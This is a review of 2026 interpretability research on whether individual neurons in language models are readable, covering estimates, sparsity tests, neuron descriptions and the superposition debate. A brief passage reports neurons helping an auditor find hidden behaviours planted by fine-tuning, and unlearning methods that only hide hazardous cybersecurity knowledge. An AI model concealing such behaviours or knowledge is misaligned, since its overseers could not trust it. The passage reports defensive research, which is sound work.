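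Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames an older design that made it hard for deep layers to learn well, and weak tools for studying those layers. He retrained the network with newer design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of space caused superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

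A readable new network doesn't prove that the old one was readable, so Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed its most confusing neurons during training. He reports that these neurons expanded to respond to related inputs, a process he calls recursive generalization. In his example from text, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that its inputs were unrelated.

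Superposition predicts that two features can share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together, while recursive generalization predicts that each new meaning of a neuron grows out of an earlier one. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, Heimersheim likes the idea of recursive generalization, although he doubts the essay's larger claims. He describes a neuron that first detects meadows and later helps represent dogs, because people often photograph dogs in meadows.

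People can invent a connection between almost any two things, so finding a plausible link after training is weak evidence for recursive generalization, unless someone who doesn't know which pairs are real finds links between randomly paired inputs less plausible. Watching a neuron acquire its meanings one at a time, as Cammarata did, is better evidence because it shows the order in which they appeared.

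### What the 90% estimate counts

Cammarata also gave a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. By this estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, though the two jobs could differ.

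This is far higher than earlier estimates. In 2023, the typical neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 for readability, and only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure in an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. But those projects used different models and standards, so the increase doesn't measure how much neurons have changed.

The 90% also depends on several choices:

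- **How weak an activation has to be before it stops counting.** A neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.
- **How to set the threshold.** Researchers can include a fixed percentage of a neuron's activations or everything above a fraction of its maximum.
- **What counts as one job.** The same idiom in two languages could count as one thing or two.
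- **What the tool looks at.** Some apparently unrelated activations of a neuron for the Titanic turned out to predict that the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

When Cammarata looked only at strong activations in some smaller samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against treating any single score as precise. The estimate is most useful as a testable claim that arbitrary mixtures are uncommon among strong activations.

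### Removing the weak activations

Ignoring weak activations makes sense only if the network barely uses them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its feedforward layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. An additional shared expert is active for every token.

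In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations for each token, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert unchanged. The loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall by about 6%. Most of the neurons' influence therefore comes from strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues place roughly above the 97th percentile for positive values and below the 3rd for negative ones.

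A small rise in average loss can hide damage to a particular ability. The researchers also discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those in which a neuron's gate and input sums are both negative. In Gerstner and Schütze's study, the "again" neuron showed its clearest pattern with this combination. Such activations are usually small, so a cutoff based only on strength could remove useful ones.

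### Describing and predicting the strong activations

Tigges and colleagues also examined what makes each neuron fire and which later parts of the network use its output. They grouped the cases where a neuron fires and works in a similar way into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had several. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

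Grouping activations by how the network uses them can reveal a connection that the texts alone don't show. It also changes what counts as one mode, because two topics that seem unrelated to a reader can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The researchers tested these descriptions in several ways:

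In the detection test, a language model used only the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the inactive passages were random text. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, guessing would be right 50% of the time. But random text makes the test easy, because it rarely contains near misses like "bus stop" that would show that a description is too broad.

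High accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the model correctly predicts whether it fires for 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones. Among 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones but also wrongly flag 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of the passages it flags would be active.

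In the simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. Removing a neuron damages the network's predictions, and the researchers measured how much of that damage the simulated activations could undo. For strong activations, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 but only 0.008 of this could be undone, 73% would be about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

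Models used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This goes beyond summarizing known examples, but it doesn't test whether a description is complete. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a writer who knew only about Colorado could produce a very strong activation without discovering the response to tornadoes.

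The simulation test is the most informative of the three because its score depends on both the strength of the predicted activations and their effect in the network. But it covers only the activations that Tigges and colleagues consider most readable.

### What a neuron adds to the network

A neuron can have several unrelated triggers and still do only one thing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics look unrelated in a list of triggers, but the same name fits both. An automatic description of the neuron's triggers didn't mention "John".

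A neuron's output vector shows what effect the neuron can have on the rest of the network, because the vector is the same for every input. The input determines only whether the neuron adds the vector, in what amount and with which sign.

Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives how much each entry of one vector changes when each entry of an earlier vector changes slightly. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions and uses the average to find the words or concepts that a vector makes the model more likely to express.

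The average can be noisy because, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates*, some positions contribute very unreliable gradients. Their improved lens mostly discards groups of positions with poor results. Both lenses are designed to find concepts that the model could put into words, so they may be less informative about a neuron that helps keep track of a sentence's structure.

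Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

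The 1% figure measures something narrower than polysemanticity. The "John" neuron would pass because it adds only one concept in each case, although its triggers cover two topics. A neuron's output also doesn't show when the neuron will be active. In the exclusive-or network, the readout h₁ − 2·h₂ shows that the first neuron pushes the answer up and the second pushes it down, but not that the second is active only when both inputs are 1. Predicting what a network will do requires knowing both what triggers its neurons and what they output.

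### Neurons as detectors

When someone uses a neuron as a detector, what activates it matters more than what it outputs. A high activation of the "John" neuron wouldn't reliably identify discussions of password cracking, because the neuron also responds to the Bible. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and J-lens results. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

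Trained classifiers did better, which isn't surprising. A linear probe on all the neurons can reproduce a single-neuron detector by setting every other weight to zero, and it can also combine neurons when that works better. With enough representative examples, it should therefore do at least as well. But a single-neuron detector needs no labeled training data, which is useful for a new kind of harmful request. A person can also check the neuron's description before using the detector.

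The neurons' output vectors worked better for steering (changing a model's behavior by adding a vector to its residual stream). They were about as effective as vectors from trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that fine-tuning had added to a model. In another test, Shone and Dunlap studied methods meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from models and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead. Readable neurons can therefore be useful even if they don't explain everything a model does.

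### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured sparsity in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the study found how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their feedforward neurons on every token instead of only those in selected experts.

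In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
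| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one minute per neuron, reading 286,000 descriptions for a single token would take more than two years of full-time work. Many descriptions would be reusable for other tokens, and software could do much of the reading. Even so, readable neurons don't automatically make a large model easy to understand, because there are so many to read.

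Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons is compatible with this because it explains only the choice between two verb forms, with the other neurons held at their averages. The 23-model study sets the other neurons to zero and requires the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. Predicting ordinary text depends on many abilities at once.

Part of the increase may come from the 2.9% limit. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute change. The limit is 0.087 for a loss of 3 but 0.058 for a loss of 2. Using a fixed absolute limit would show how much of the increase this explains.

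The study also questions the figures for mixture-of-experts models. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together instead of keeping the whole shared expert, the model needed 12% to stay within the limit, which is still sparse but less so than the original 7.8%.

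The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly code to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialize in code, even if they would also respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means instead of the router and found neurons that looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model from Goodfire's paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

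### Which texts the tests cover

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used to reach its conclusions. People want to understand language models partly to anticipate unexpected behavior, so descriptions that work on familiar text may fail where they are most needed.

The post suggests testing neurons on nonsense text, unusual tokens that make models behave strangely, attempts to bypass safety rules, and the system instructions that models get extra training to follow. It also suggests testing them on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. For example, researchers could invent a small random environment, list some observations from it and ask the model to predict the next one. A neuron's description might not explain what the neuron does in such a task, because the pattern didn't exist when the model was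 trained.

These tests would address the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where an entry of the feature vector seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset. testingthewaters also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. If a prompt asks for the capital of Texas, a description of a Texas neuron may add little. The description would be more valuable if it helped predict a mistake that wasn't obvious from the prompt.

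### More computations than neurons

Even if most neurons are readable, the network's computation may depend on combinations of them. Heimersheim still thinks superposition is more likely than not. Language models seem to do more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, and he doesn't see how neurons with one meaning each could do this. He also worries that explanations based on the strongest examples are plausible but incomplete. He wrote his critique before Tigges and colleagues published their tests of weak activations, and said that their paper might change his mind.

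Combinations of readable neurons could explain some of the difference. There are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons out of 100, and Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that models use several related neurons to recall a fact. But a weighted sum of 100 neurons has only 100 weights, so it can't produce an arbitrary yes-or-no output for each combination. The neurons can therefore store far fewer independent facts than there are combinations.

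Heimersheim also objects to Cammarata's evidence against superposition. Many of the essay's experiments retrained a layer with very few neurons, in some cases only 10, while superposition works best in layers with many dimensions. The typical overlap between two random directions in n dimensions, measured by the size of their cosine, is about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. If 10 features are active, each with a strength of 1, their combined interference with another feature of strength 1 is typically about 1 in the small layer, as large as that feature's own signal, and about 0.03 in the large one. The absence of superposition in small layers is therefore weak evidence that large layers lack it.

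The triangle with three features in two dimensions shows that small layers can store overlapping features when they are rarely active together. Heimersheim distinguishes this storage from computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more functions than it has neurons, and a network could do one without the other.

Linsefors (2026) writes in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that she expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feedforward (MLP) layers. Her reasons are that the stream needs more compression, that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also notes that one method for splitting a model's weights into components yielded fewer active components in the feedforward layers than there were neurons. If she is right,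 researchers may be able to read the neurons directly but still need other methods for the residual stream.

A network can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition, that is, without storing more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that this can happen when the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons, as with the rotated exclusive-or features. Evidence against superposition therefore doesn't show that the neuron axes are the right directions to read.

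Reactions to the essay were divided. According to the news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. inneratom-ai has invited Goodfire to respond to its measurements and plans a labeling study to test the 90% estimate.
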